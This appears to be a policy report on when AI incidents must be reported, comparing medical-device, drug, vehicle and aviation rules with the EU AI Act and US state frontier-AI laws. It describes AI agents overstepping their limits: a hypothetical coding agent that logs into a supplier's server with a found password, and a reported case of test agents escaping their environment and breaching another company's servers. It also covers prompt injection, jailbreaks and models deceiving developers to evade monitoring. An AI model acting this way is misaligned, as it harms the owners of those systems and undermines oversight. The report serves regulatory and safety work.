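# Incident reporting deadlines and reportability thresholds for general-purpose AI systems

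## How incident reporting works, and how AI models differ from other products

Incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a government agency, about an event in which a product or activity caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear power stations have done it for decades. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes mandatory reporting, where the law requires an organisation to report certain events, from voluntary reporting and from citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they have seen.

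The EU and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require incident reporting for the most capable AI models. Lawmakers can borrow from older reporting regimes, but those developed around products that mostly stay the same after leaving the factory. An AI model can change every week under the same name and may be part of thousands of other companies' products. Whether the older rules suit AI models depends on how those rules work in detail.

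### What a mandatory report is for

A report can warn other users, so that when one hospital's device fails, other hospitals can stop using theirs. It can prompt the maker to repair or withdraw the product. People can also learn from many reports together, which reveal patterns that a single case would not. Reports support enforcement too, since a regulator needs evidence before it can act against a company that broke a rule or failed to disclose a known danger.

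Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, see learning as a particular advantage of incident reporting for AI. Regulators who collect reports of bad outcomes do not have to predict every kind of harm in advance, which helps when a technology's risks are still largely uncertain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify two purposes of incident reporting, learning and accountability, and find that few systems achieve both. The two purposes require opposite designs. People tend not to report incidents if they expect to be fined for them, so systems designed for learning promise leniency, whereas mandatory reports to a regulator lean towards accountability.

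The evidence that reporting reduces harm is encouraging but thin. A 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in US states that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practice. Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry examines its own failures. Better equipment and training also contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of reporting alone. A legal duty does not guarantee reports either. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with legal requirements to report bad reactions to vaccines.

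### From event to corrective action

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, runs at twice the rate on its display, and the patient needs emergency treatment. The manufacturer learns of this only after a nurse notices that the drug bag has emptied too early and the hospital's technician calls the company. Detection often depends on people passing on what they notice. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%.

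The manufacturer's safety staff then compare what they know with the reportability threshold, the legal test for whether the company has to report. The threshold's wording affects which incidents companies report. Some US state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies in those states did not report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key. States that ended the exemption for these thefts had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. If a threshold is too low, trivial reports overwhelm the agency.

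If the event passes the test, the company must send a notice by the reporting deadline. The clock usually starts at awareness, which is when the law treats the company as knowing of the incident. The notice includes the pump's model and serial number and a description of what happened. Many regimes use staged reporting, in which the company sends a short early notice, then fuller reports as engineers take the pump apart.

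Agency staff enter the notice in a database and find that four other hospitals have described the same fault in pumps with the same software, so the mishap is part of a pattern. The manufacturer traces the error, sends out corrected software and warns every hospital that owns the pump, while the agency checks whether the correction works and whether the company reported on time.

Reporting works smoothly in the pump case because a trained person saw the harm happen and the pump can still be examined afterwards. Faults in AI services leave less evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of faults in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were operational faults, which the provider had every reason to watch for. Harm spread thinly across many people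 outside the company is harder to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that some of it will be discovered only if those people complain.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses, defects and vulnerabilities

Five terms recur in reporting rules, and writers often confuse them. The examples below all involve an AI agent that manages a company's customer records. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to take actions as well as answer questions.

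| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or capability that makes harm possible | The agent holds a password that lets it delete every record |
| Defect | A fault in design, production or updating | After an update, the agent no longer asks for approval before it deletes files |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit | Hidden text on a web page can make the agent obey the page's author |
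| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The agent starts a mass deletion and an engineer cuts its connection in time |
| Incident | An event that caused harm | The agent deletes the records and the company loses a week of orders |

Hazards, defects and vulnerabilities are conditions that can exist for years without consequence, whereas near misses and incidents are events. The editors of the AI Incident Database apply this distinction to a news story about small alterations that had made street signs unreadable to image-recognition software. They do not count it as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

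Near misses far outnumber accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that requires reports only when harm occurs therefore misses most of the incidents that companies and agencies could learn from, though it also spares them most of the paperwork.

### Three definitions of an AI incident

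There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that harm has happened. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard". The OECD's hazards therefore include events, such as near misses, whereas Wei and Heim use "hazard" only for conditions.

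The AI Incident Database has broader criteria. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts near harm as well as harm, and accepts allegations that no court or regulator has confirmed. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

The EU's AI Act is the narrowest of the three. It defines only a "serious incident", and the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page lists four outcomes to which an incident or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly lead:

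- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One of the database's examples shows how the definitions differ. A fraudster clones a relative's voice with AI, and a bank employee stops the victim just before they transfer money. Atherton and McGregor count this as a near-harm event that belongs in the database. Under the OECD's definitions, it is at most a hazard. It is not a serious incident under the AI Act, because none of the listed harms occurred. If the victim had lost a modest sum, the case would meet the OECD's definition of an incident, but probably not the Act's definition of a serious incident, because the harm to property has to be serious.

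Atherton and McGregor usually leave out events that a built-in safeguard stopped, so their definition would normally exclude a cyberattack blocked by the model's own filter. It does include an attack that a bystander happens to interrupt. If hackers used an AI system to black out a city for six hours before engineers restored the power, the blackout would count as an incident under the OECD's definition. Because the AI Act's infrastructure test contains the word "irreversible", the blackout would meet that test only if something about it was beyond repair, although a death or serious damage to property could still make it reportable.

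Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether the same failure recurring in a thousand deployments of one model is one incident or a thousand. Comparisons of totals from different collections are therefore unreliable.

### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Defining the event is only one of the choices that a lawmaker faces. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical fields in the United States, from dams to pesticides, and sorted them along seven dimensions:

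1. the policy goal, which is learning or accountability;
2. who submits reports and who receives them;
3. the type of incident, which may concern safety, rights or security;
4. how far the risk has to develop before a report is due, from a mere hazard to actual harm;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
6. whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or unknown even to the recipient;
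7. what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

The framework is useful for analysing a statute, but its recommendations don't fully cover the subject of this report because Wei and Heim exclude security incidents. They explain why such incidents need separate consideration. Publishing the details of a vulnerability can help attackers, whereas people can use the details of a safety hazard to avoid it. Engineers can often fix a security hole permanently, but a model's bad behaviour is probabilistic, so a correction may make it rarer without eliminating it.

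### General-purpose models and the companies around them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The AI Act defines it in much the same way and separates the model from the AI system built on it, which *Recital 97* justifies by the need for legal certainty. The model is the trained core, and it becomes a system that people can use once it has an interface and, usually, some tools. On the European Commission's reading, an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system.

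An AI model reaches the people it affects through several parties. A developer trains the model and becomes a "provider" under the Act once it puts the model on the market. A downstream provider, such as a software firm, might build a customer-service agent on the model. A bank that runs the agent under its own authority is the deployer, and the bank's customers are the users. One company may have several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot.

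Knowledge of an incident is divided among the parties in this chain. The bank hears the customer's complaint but cannot inspect the model. The developer may have a log of the conversation but does not know that money went missing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a case in which one company's agent passes malicious code or instructions to another company's agent, and the first company would not observe the effect. Investigators also lack information, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that they may need deeper access to a developer's private systems than the public gets. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download may have no logs at all.

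Different companies' models can also share a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues note that jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, often work on models from several developers. A report about one company's model may therefore contain a warning for its competitors and for every firm that has built on their models, whereas the pump manufacturer could write to a known list of hospitals.

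### What can change after release

The pump had a serial number and a software version, and between them these told the engineers what they were looking at. The name of an AI product tells them much less. Behind it, at least six things can change:

- The weights are the numbers that the model acquired in training and that determine how it responds. A developer can replace them with a newly trained set and keep the product's name.
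- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of examples. Developers do it, some let customers do it, and anybody with downloaded weights can do it, including people who want to remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests.
- Safety filters are separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Staff can tighten or loosen them without touching the weights.
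- System instructions are text that the developer or downstream provider places ahead of the user's request. Editing a sentence there can change what the model will agree to do.
- Tools connect the model to other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. A model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry one out once it has them.
- Routing sends each request to one of several models, depending on its difficulty or on how busy the servers are. Two people who use the same product in the same minute may get answers from different models.

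For an investigation, a model version is the combination of weights, safeguards, instructions and tools in use at a given time. Different companies may control different parts of it. The developer might replace the weights on Monday, the downstream provider might rewrite the instructions on Tuesday, and the bank might connect a payment tool on Wednesday, with nobody recording the full combination. An engineer who tries to reproduce Wednesday's failure a week later may be testing something else. Even with the right version, the same request can produce different answers, so a failed attempt to reproduce the fault is weak evidence that there was no fault. Sidhu and colleagues therefore ask for the model version and deployment configuration in their proposed report template.

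### Target, tool or source

A cyber incident is an intrusion or other security event that affects computers, networks or data. An AI model can have three roles in a cyber incident.

An AI model is the target when somebody attacks it or the system around it. A thief may copy the weights, or, in an example from Atherton and McGregor, an attacker may manipulate a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. The model is the tool when a human attacker uses it against someone else, for instance to write malicious code, and it may be working exactly as designed. It is the source when it takes a harmful action without an attacker telling it to. For example, an agent with a routine task might break through an access barrier that is in its way. Wei and Heim list a real case of harm in which a general-purpose AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

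Existing terms fit these roles unevenly. Atherton and McGregor offer their editors the categories of security, misuse and failure, which roughly correspond to target, tool and source. Wei and Heim, however, treat a security incident as one in which a person outside the system exploits a weakness in it. That describes an attack on a model well enough, but it doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company's network unprompted. The victim of such a break-in has certainly suffered a security incident, but there is no sensible way to answer a form that asks for the attacker's identity and motive.

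The model's role in an incident also affects who is likely to find out about it. A developer has a fair chance of noticing the theft of its weights. When a criminal uses a model as a tool, the victim sees an intrusion but may never learn that AI was involved. The evidence is in the developer's logs, or on the criminal's computer if the weights were free to download. A model can also have more than one role in the same incident. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that a bank's agent reads, and the agent might then send malicious files to the bank's suppliers. The model is first a target and then a tool, and the suppliers, who are harmed, know only that the files came from the bank.

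## What product-safety laws require companies to report

In the infusion pump case, a patient needed emergency treatment, so the manufacturer clearly had something to report. It is less clear whether a company must report a fault when a nurse stops the pump in time, or when an engineer finds the fault in a laboratory before any patient has used the pump. Product-safety laws differ in how they treat such cases, which matters for AI because many intrusions end before anyone can identify damage.

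Four kinds of test recur in these laws, and most laws use more than one. A harm test covers events in which someone suffered an injury or loss. A recurrence test depends on what would follow if the same failure happened again. A defect test covers dangerous faults in a product, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An expectedness test covers events that depart from what the maker had documented in advance.

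| Products | What triggers a report | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed; a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | Harm, recurrence |
| EU medical devices | An incident that led or might lead to death or serious harm to health; a significant rise in lesser events; a non-compliant device that presents a serious risk | All four |
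| US medicines | An adverse event that is both serious and unexpected | Harm and expectedness together |
| US consumer products | A defect that could create a substantial product hazard; an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death; a breach of a safety standard | Defect |
| EU consumer products | An accident that kills or seriously harms someone; a dangerous product | Harm, defect |
| US automated vehicles | A sufficiently serious crash with automation recently in use | Harm |
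| Civil aviation | An accident; an event that endangered an aircraft or could have done so | Harm, recurrence |

### Harm that has already happened

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applies a harm test to automated driving through its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash if its system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough, for instance because someone died or went to hospital, or because the car hit a pedestrian. The company must report whether or not its software was to blame, even if another driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi and ends up in hospital.

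Under the order, whether a crash must be reported depends on timing rather than causation, so the company and the regulator avoid an argument about the cause that could last months. As a result, some reports cover crashes in which the software did nothing wrong. The order applies only to crashes, so it doesn't cover near misses, such as a car running a red light at an empty junction.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer goods since December 2024, is less clear about causation. Manufacturers must report an accident "caused by" a product, but the regulation describes such accidents as occurrences that are "associated with the use of" the product and led to death or serious effects on health. If somebody feels dizzy and falls off a ladder, the fall is associated with the ladder's use, but the ladder may not have caused it. A cautious manufacturer would report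 the fall, but others could argue that they don't have to.

American medical device law uses deliberately weak causal language to deal with the same uncertainty. A manufacturer must report when it has information from any source that "reasonably suggests" that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. This wording comes from *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, as it stood in June 2026. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

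The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this rule, and its nonbinding guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), explains how the agency interprets it. A device can contribute to an injury without breaking. A confusing display that leads a nurse to enter the wrong dose counts as contributing, because user errors often point to a design problem. So does a diagnostic device whose failure harms a patient indirectly. If a surgeon thinks the device worked and a colleague thinks it failed, the manufacturer has to investigate and weigh both opinions. It can decide not to report if a doctor, biomedical engineer or other qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device played no part, but it has to keep a record of the reasoning.

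Harm tests require a report only after someone is hurt, so they produce relatively few trivial reports but give no warning before the first injury. They also depend on someone connecting the harm to the product, which is easier when a bedside pump injures a patient than when a criminal uses stolen data a year after the theft.

### Harm that could follow if it happened again

The US device rule also covers malfunctions that have injured nobody. A manufacturer must report one if a repeat of it, in the same device or a similar one that it sells, would be "likely to cause or contribute to" somebody's death or serious injury. The manufacturer works through this in steps:

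1. Did the device malfunction? It did if it failed to meet its performance specifications or otherwise to perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the label.
2. Assume that the malfunction happens again. The manufacturer doesn't estimate how probable that is, because the FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will recur.
3. Would the recurrence be likely to kill or seriously injure someone?

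Under FDA guidance, a malfunction counts as "likely" to cause death or serious injury if the chance of either on a recurrence is "not remote", which is a lower threshold than the word suggests. A failure of the device's essential function can also qualify if it makes treatment or monitoring less effective and could contribute to such harm. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that every later case of it is reportable. That presumption lasts until two years have passed without another death or serious injury, or until the manufacturer has data showing that the likelihood of one is remote.

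A manufacturer must report a pump that runs too fast even if a nurse notices and unplugs it before it harms the patient, because a nurse may not be in the room next time. A fault that a technician can easily correct during routine servicing is also reportable, because the device still failed.

The guidance also deals with a manufacturer that has been reporting every delayed operation for years. The FDA replies that a delay alone is not a reason to report. When the patient remained stable, the event may still be reportable if a device malfunctioned, such as when a suture broke, but a surgical team setting up the wrong size of device is not a malfunction.

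EU medical device law also requires manufacturers to report some near misses. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) defines a serious incident as one that led, or "might have led or might lead", to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. In the text as adopted, a causal link between device and incident needs only to be "reasonably possible", and a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. An authority that hears of an incident from a patient or a doctor tells the manufacturer. If the manufacturer doesn't think the incident is serious, it must explain why, and the authority can overrule it.

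Aviation rules leave less to the company's judgement because they list many reportable events by name. US aircraft operators must tell the National Transportation Safety Board about accidents and listed incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. EU law defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". Its lists of reportable events include runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. A pilot who taxis onto a runway by mistake therefore doesn't have to judge whether it could have caused a collision.

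The weakness of these tests is the number of reports they can generate. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade body, says that serious incident reports have risen by more than 20% under the current EU rules while corrective actions have risen by only 1%. It concludes that the extra reports have not made devices safer. That may be true, but MedTech Europe wants lighter rules, and the two figures need not rise together because one software correction can resolve hundreds of reports about the same fault. The European Commission proposed revising the rules in December 2025, and the Council of the European Union expects the European Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027.

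Under the existing EU regulation, a manufacturer that knows the root cause of a group of similar incidents, or has already acted on it, can agree with the authority to send periodic summaries instead of individual reports. The authority still learns how often the fault occurs but doesn't have to open a new file for each incident.

### A defect found before anyone is hurt

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act can require companies to report a product before any incident has occurred. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product "contains a defect which could create a substantial product hazard". They must also report a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or that doesn't meet certain safety standards. Whether a hazard is substantial depends on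 factors such as the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. A heater with a small chance of catching fire can therefore be reportable if a million households own one.

A product can be dangerous without being defective. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations give the example of a knife, which can injure someone badly but has to be sharp to work. Similarly, an AI model that finds security holes for a company's own defenders may not be defective, even though attackers could also use it. A missing check that lets the model attack systems without its user's knowledge looks much more like a defect.

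EU law imposes similar duties. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must tell the authorities. Medical device manufacturers must do so when a device does not comply with the EU's medical device regulation and presents a serious risk. They must also report a "field safety corrective action", such as a recall, even if they carry it out outside the EU, unless the reason for it concerns only devices sold there.

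A defect test depends on the company knowing about a flaw, which it may discover in its own laboratory. The US rule for device importers (eCFR) specifically includes information from their own research, testing and servicing. If an employee reads a scientific article suggesting that a reportable event has occurred, the FDA also expects the manufacturer to investigate. An AI company under the same rule would have many publications to review, since security researchers regularly publish new ways to defeat models' safeguards.

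When a flaw has not yet caused harm, causal certainty depends on the company's prediction of what the flaw could do, and the company has a financial interest in predicting little harm. Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA's requirements on defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave the agency misleading answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same problems that NHTSA had identified. A defect test can give the earliest warning of the four, but it also gives a reluctant company the most room to argue.

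### Departure from what was expected

US medicines law requires a company to send a prompt individual report of any adverse event that is both "serious and unexpected". Serious events include death, a stay in hospital and lasting disability. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it, or if it is more severe or specific than the label suggests. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, an early sign of strain on the liver, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

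A drug company needs very little causal evidence before it must report an adverse event. The US definition covers any adverse event associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", because nobody can tell from a single heart attack whether a drug caused it. US companies can leave serious events that the label already lists for periodic reports. This treats known reactions as less urgent, which is reasonable unless they become more common. For medicines already on sale in the EU, companies must report each serious suspected reaction, whether or not the label lists it.

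Medical device regulators also disagree about whether companies must report expected harms. The FDA requires manufacturers to report a complication that causes serious injury even if the label warned of it. The European Union exempts expected side-effects if the manufacturer has documented them clearly in the product information, quantified them in its technical file and made them subject to trend reporting. For laboratory tests, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) has a similar exemption for "expected erroneous results". A pregnancy test that is wrong once in a hundred times will produce wrong results every day, so a single wrong result doesn't show that anything has changed. The same is true of an AI model with a known error rate.

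Under EU trend-reporting rules, a medical device manufacturer must report a "statistically significant increase" in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer states in advance how many incidents it expects, over what period it will count them and which statistical method it will use.

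A simple version of the calculation shows what such a rule would do for AI. Suppose a developer foresees λ cases a month in which its agent tries a password that nobody gave it. If the cases arise independently, the chance of seeing n or more in a month is

P(N ≥ n) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to n − 1.

If the developer expects 20 cases and 35 occur, the chance of seeing at least that many with no change in the underlying rate is about 0.15%, so the increase is hard to attribute to chance. If it expects one case and three occur, the chance is about 8%, so even a tripling is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Trend reporting is therefore good at detecting changes in common, minor events but can easily miss them in rare, serious ones.

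The assumption that cases are independent is also doubtful for software, because one faulty update can reach every customer overnight and produce a thousand cases. The count would rightly set off an alarm, but the probability attached to it would mean little. A monthly total can also rise because more people are using the agent, so the developer would have to count cases per session or per task.

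### A coding agent on someone else's server

Suppose a software company asks an AI coding agent to fix a broken program. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to a supplier's server, and starts to list the folders there. An engineer notices the connection and cuts it before the agent copies or changes anything. The tests in product-safety laws can be applied to this case by analogy if serious damage to data, computers or services takes the place of serious injury, although the laws were not written with such cases in mind.

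A reporting test based on harm does not cover the unauthorised access, because nobody has suffered the kind of injury or physical damage that these laws require, although the supplier may spend a costly week checking its systems. Lawmakers could make the access reportable by treating it as a harm in itself. Many computer-crime laws already punish access without permission, whether or not it causes damage.

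The incident probably meets the malfunction-recurrence test. The agent failed to perform as intended, since its task was to repair a program and nobody had told it to enter the supplier's server. The test then requires assuming that the malfunction happens again, so the engineer's quick reaction makes no difference, just as the nurse's made none. The result depends on what the password allowed the agent to do. If it gave an administrator's powers, the agent could delete the supplier's data on a second visit, and the company should report. A recurrence would be only a nuisance, and would not meet the test, if the password opened just a folder of public documents. The EU device definition leads to much the same result, because it covers incidents that "might have led" to serious harm.

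The defect test may cover the incident, depending on what the investigation finds. If the agent's software lets it try any password it finds without asking, every customer has the same flaw, and a larger number of customers makes the hazard more substantial. If engineers run the task fifty times and the agent works properly each time, the developer may decide that it has no defect to report. This is also the only test that could have required a report before the incident involving the supplier, because a tester who saw the agent pick up stray passwords before release would already have found the flaw.

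If the developer's documentation doesn't mention that the agent may use passwords it finds, the behaviour is unexpected. But the US medicines rule applies only to events that are both unexpected and serious, and nothing serious happened here, so an exact copy of that rule wouldn't require a report. Trend reporting wouldn't require one either, because this is a single case. A rule that covered all unexpected behaviour would include this event, but also a great many harmless oddities.

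The closest match to an AI agent logging in without permission is a runway incursion. The EU's aviation lists make entering a runway without permission reportable even if no other aircraft was near. A similar rule for AI agents would apply as soon as the agent logged in, so the company could decide whether to report without knowing what the agent had read or might have done next.

### How well the recurrence test suits cyber incidents

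The recurrence test has a large advantage for cyber incidents because it ignores luck. Whether an intrusion ends in disaster often depends on who happened to be watching. The FDA's reasoning about easily repaired devices also applies here. A quick repair doesn't change the fact that the product failed, so an incident still matters even if the developer changed the safety filter within the hour.

The central presumption, that a failure will recur, is also reasonable for AI models, even if nobody can say when. A pump with faulty software will run too fast again under the same conditions, whereas an AI model may respond differently to the same request. But with enough use, even rare failures are likely to recur. If an agent misbehaves once in a million sessions and customers run ten million sessions a day, the developer should expect about ten cases daily. Attackers also repeat whatever works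 and share it with one another.

Judging how serious a recurrence would be is harder. An infusion pump has one job, so its manufacturer can predict how a recurrence would affect a patient. A general-purpose model might suggest recipes in one product and manage a water company's network in another. Nearly every failure or almost none could be reportable, depending on how dangerous a use the developer assumes. The FDA's concept of a "similar device" doesn't resolve this, because it relies partly on devices having the same intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A workable version for AI would judge a recurrence by the access the agent had in the actual incident and by the kinds of systems on which customers run it with similar access.

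The test also requires a malfunction, so it fits some cyber incidents much better than others. It works well when the model is the source of the incident, as in the coding example. It can work when the model is the target, as when hidden text on a web page takes control of an agent that should have ignored it. It works badly when a human attacker uses the model as a tool, because writing an effective hacking program on request is not a malfunction.

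A developer's own promises can change what counts as a malfunction. In the US, a medical device's specifications include the claims on its label. By analogy, if a developer advertised that its model refuses to help with break-ins, it would be a malfunction if the model helped with one. The same behavior wouldn't be a malfunction if the developer had promised nothing, so the more careful company could have the greater duty to report. Warnings could also let companies report less. If a device's label says that it doesn't work with another company's component, the FDA doesn't count the resulting failure as a malfunction, though any death or serious injury remains reportable. An AI developer could similarly warn customers never to connect its agent to live systems, knowing that most of them will, and then not report the near misses that follow.

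The malfunction requirement does at least help limit the number of reports. A large provider's filters may block many dangerous requests every day, and these would not be reportable because the filters worked as intended. An intrusion that got past every safeguard and ended only because an engineer happened to notice it would be reportable. Atherton and McGregor draw a similar line when they decide which near misses belong in the AI Incident Database.

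### Expected behaviour without an agreed list

An expectedness test needs something to compare events with. A medicine has a label, which draws on clinical trials and carries the same regulator-approved warnings on every packet. General-purpose AI models have no agreed list of expected behaviour. Each developer decides how to document its models, and one may discuss a behaviour that another leaves out, so the same event could be expected at one company and unexpected at its competitor.

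Even a careful developer would struggle to complete such a list, because its model can attempt almost any task and the companies that build on it add tools and instructions the developer has never seen. A list written for one model version may also be wrong for the next. This is a strong objection to copying the rule for medicines, where the active ingredient stays the same from year to year.

Developers may also be tempted to write the list too broadly. If documented behaviour is exempt from individual reporting, a developer can file fewer reports by warning that its agent "may occasionally exceed its permissions". EU device law offers some protection against this by requiring side-effects to be quantified. That warning contains no number, so it would not qualify, and a developer that did supply a number would have to report a significant rise above it. The FDA has a simpler rule, which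 denies the exemption whenever somebody suffers serious harm.

For intrusions, it may be better to judge an agent's actions by whether it had permission to enter a system. This test doesn't require a list of everything a model might do. Similarly, airlines don't need a list of every mistake a pilot could make, because air traffic controllers tell pilots where they may fly. Wei and Heim include procedural violations among the possible bases for a reporting threshold, alongside outcomes and system behaviours, though they leave open which would suit AI.

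Permission has to come from the owner of the system that the agent enters. If only the operator's instructions counted, a criminal who told an agent to break into a hospital's system would have authorised the break-in. Permissions can be unclear. An operator might tell an agent to "fix whatever is broken" without specifying whether it may log in to a supplier's server, and the supplier may have shared the password with the company years ago for some other purpose. But an investigator can examine a contract, an account's settings and the server's log, which are more reliable evidence than an argument about what a language model could have been expected to do.

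Whichever comparison a lawmaker chooses, the threshold has to reflect the purpose of the reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the desired outcome and being ready to adjust a metric's level or replace the metric if it stops working. A regulator that mainly wants to learn about new failures should hear about the coding agent even though it did no damage, because the unexpected intrusion reveals something the developer's tests missed. A regulator that mainly wants to hold companies accountable for damage will find little to act on, since an engineer ended the intrusion within seconds.

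## Which AI incidents must be reported

The coding agent that logged in to a supplier's server was a hypothetical example, but a similar and much larger incident happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public and the European Commission's AI Office about the breach. Lawyers still disagree about whether any law required it to.

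The EU and three US states have binding rules, each with its own reportability threshold. In October 2026, the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA added voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Event covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 |
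| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | In force from the start of 2027 |
| US federal key practices | Organisations that train or test AI agents | A control incident or near miss | Voluntary |

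### Serious incidents in EU law

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, the EU's class for the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

An incident is serious only if it leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49), which concern health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. Unauthorised access to a computer isn't on the list, so an intrusion counts only if it leads to one of those harms. The Act also has no equivalent of the words "might have led", which make near misses reportable under the EU's medical device rules.

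The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this. For example, it is unclear whether copying a company's source code harms its property, since the company still has the original.

The Code of Practice fills part of the gap by listing serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of incident. Its examples include cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of the company, including by the model itself. But signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that it isn't binding. If a provider refused to report an intrusion and the case went to court, the judges would have to interpret the Act itself, and they might well decide that a code and a guidance document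 can't add a fifth harm to its list.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities. In draft guidance on this duty, the European Commission (2025) interprets "malfunction" broadly enough to include a temporary outage or unexpected behaviour, but infringements of fundamental rights would be reportable only if they are significant and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman. The Commission planned for a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, Latham & Watkins report. The draft does not cover Article 55, according to Freshfields, so it gives providers of general-purpose models no direct help, even though both duties rely on the same definition.

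### Critical safety incidents in three US states

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
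2. a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in circumstances that show a greater catastrophic risk.

California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

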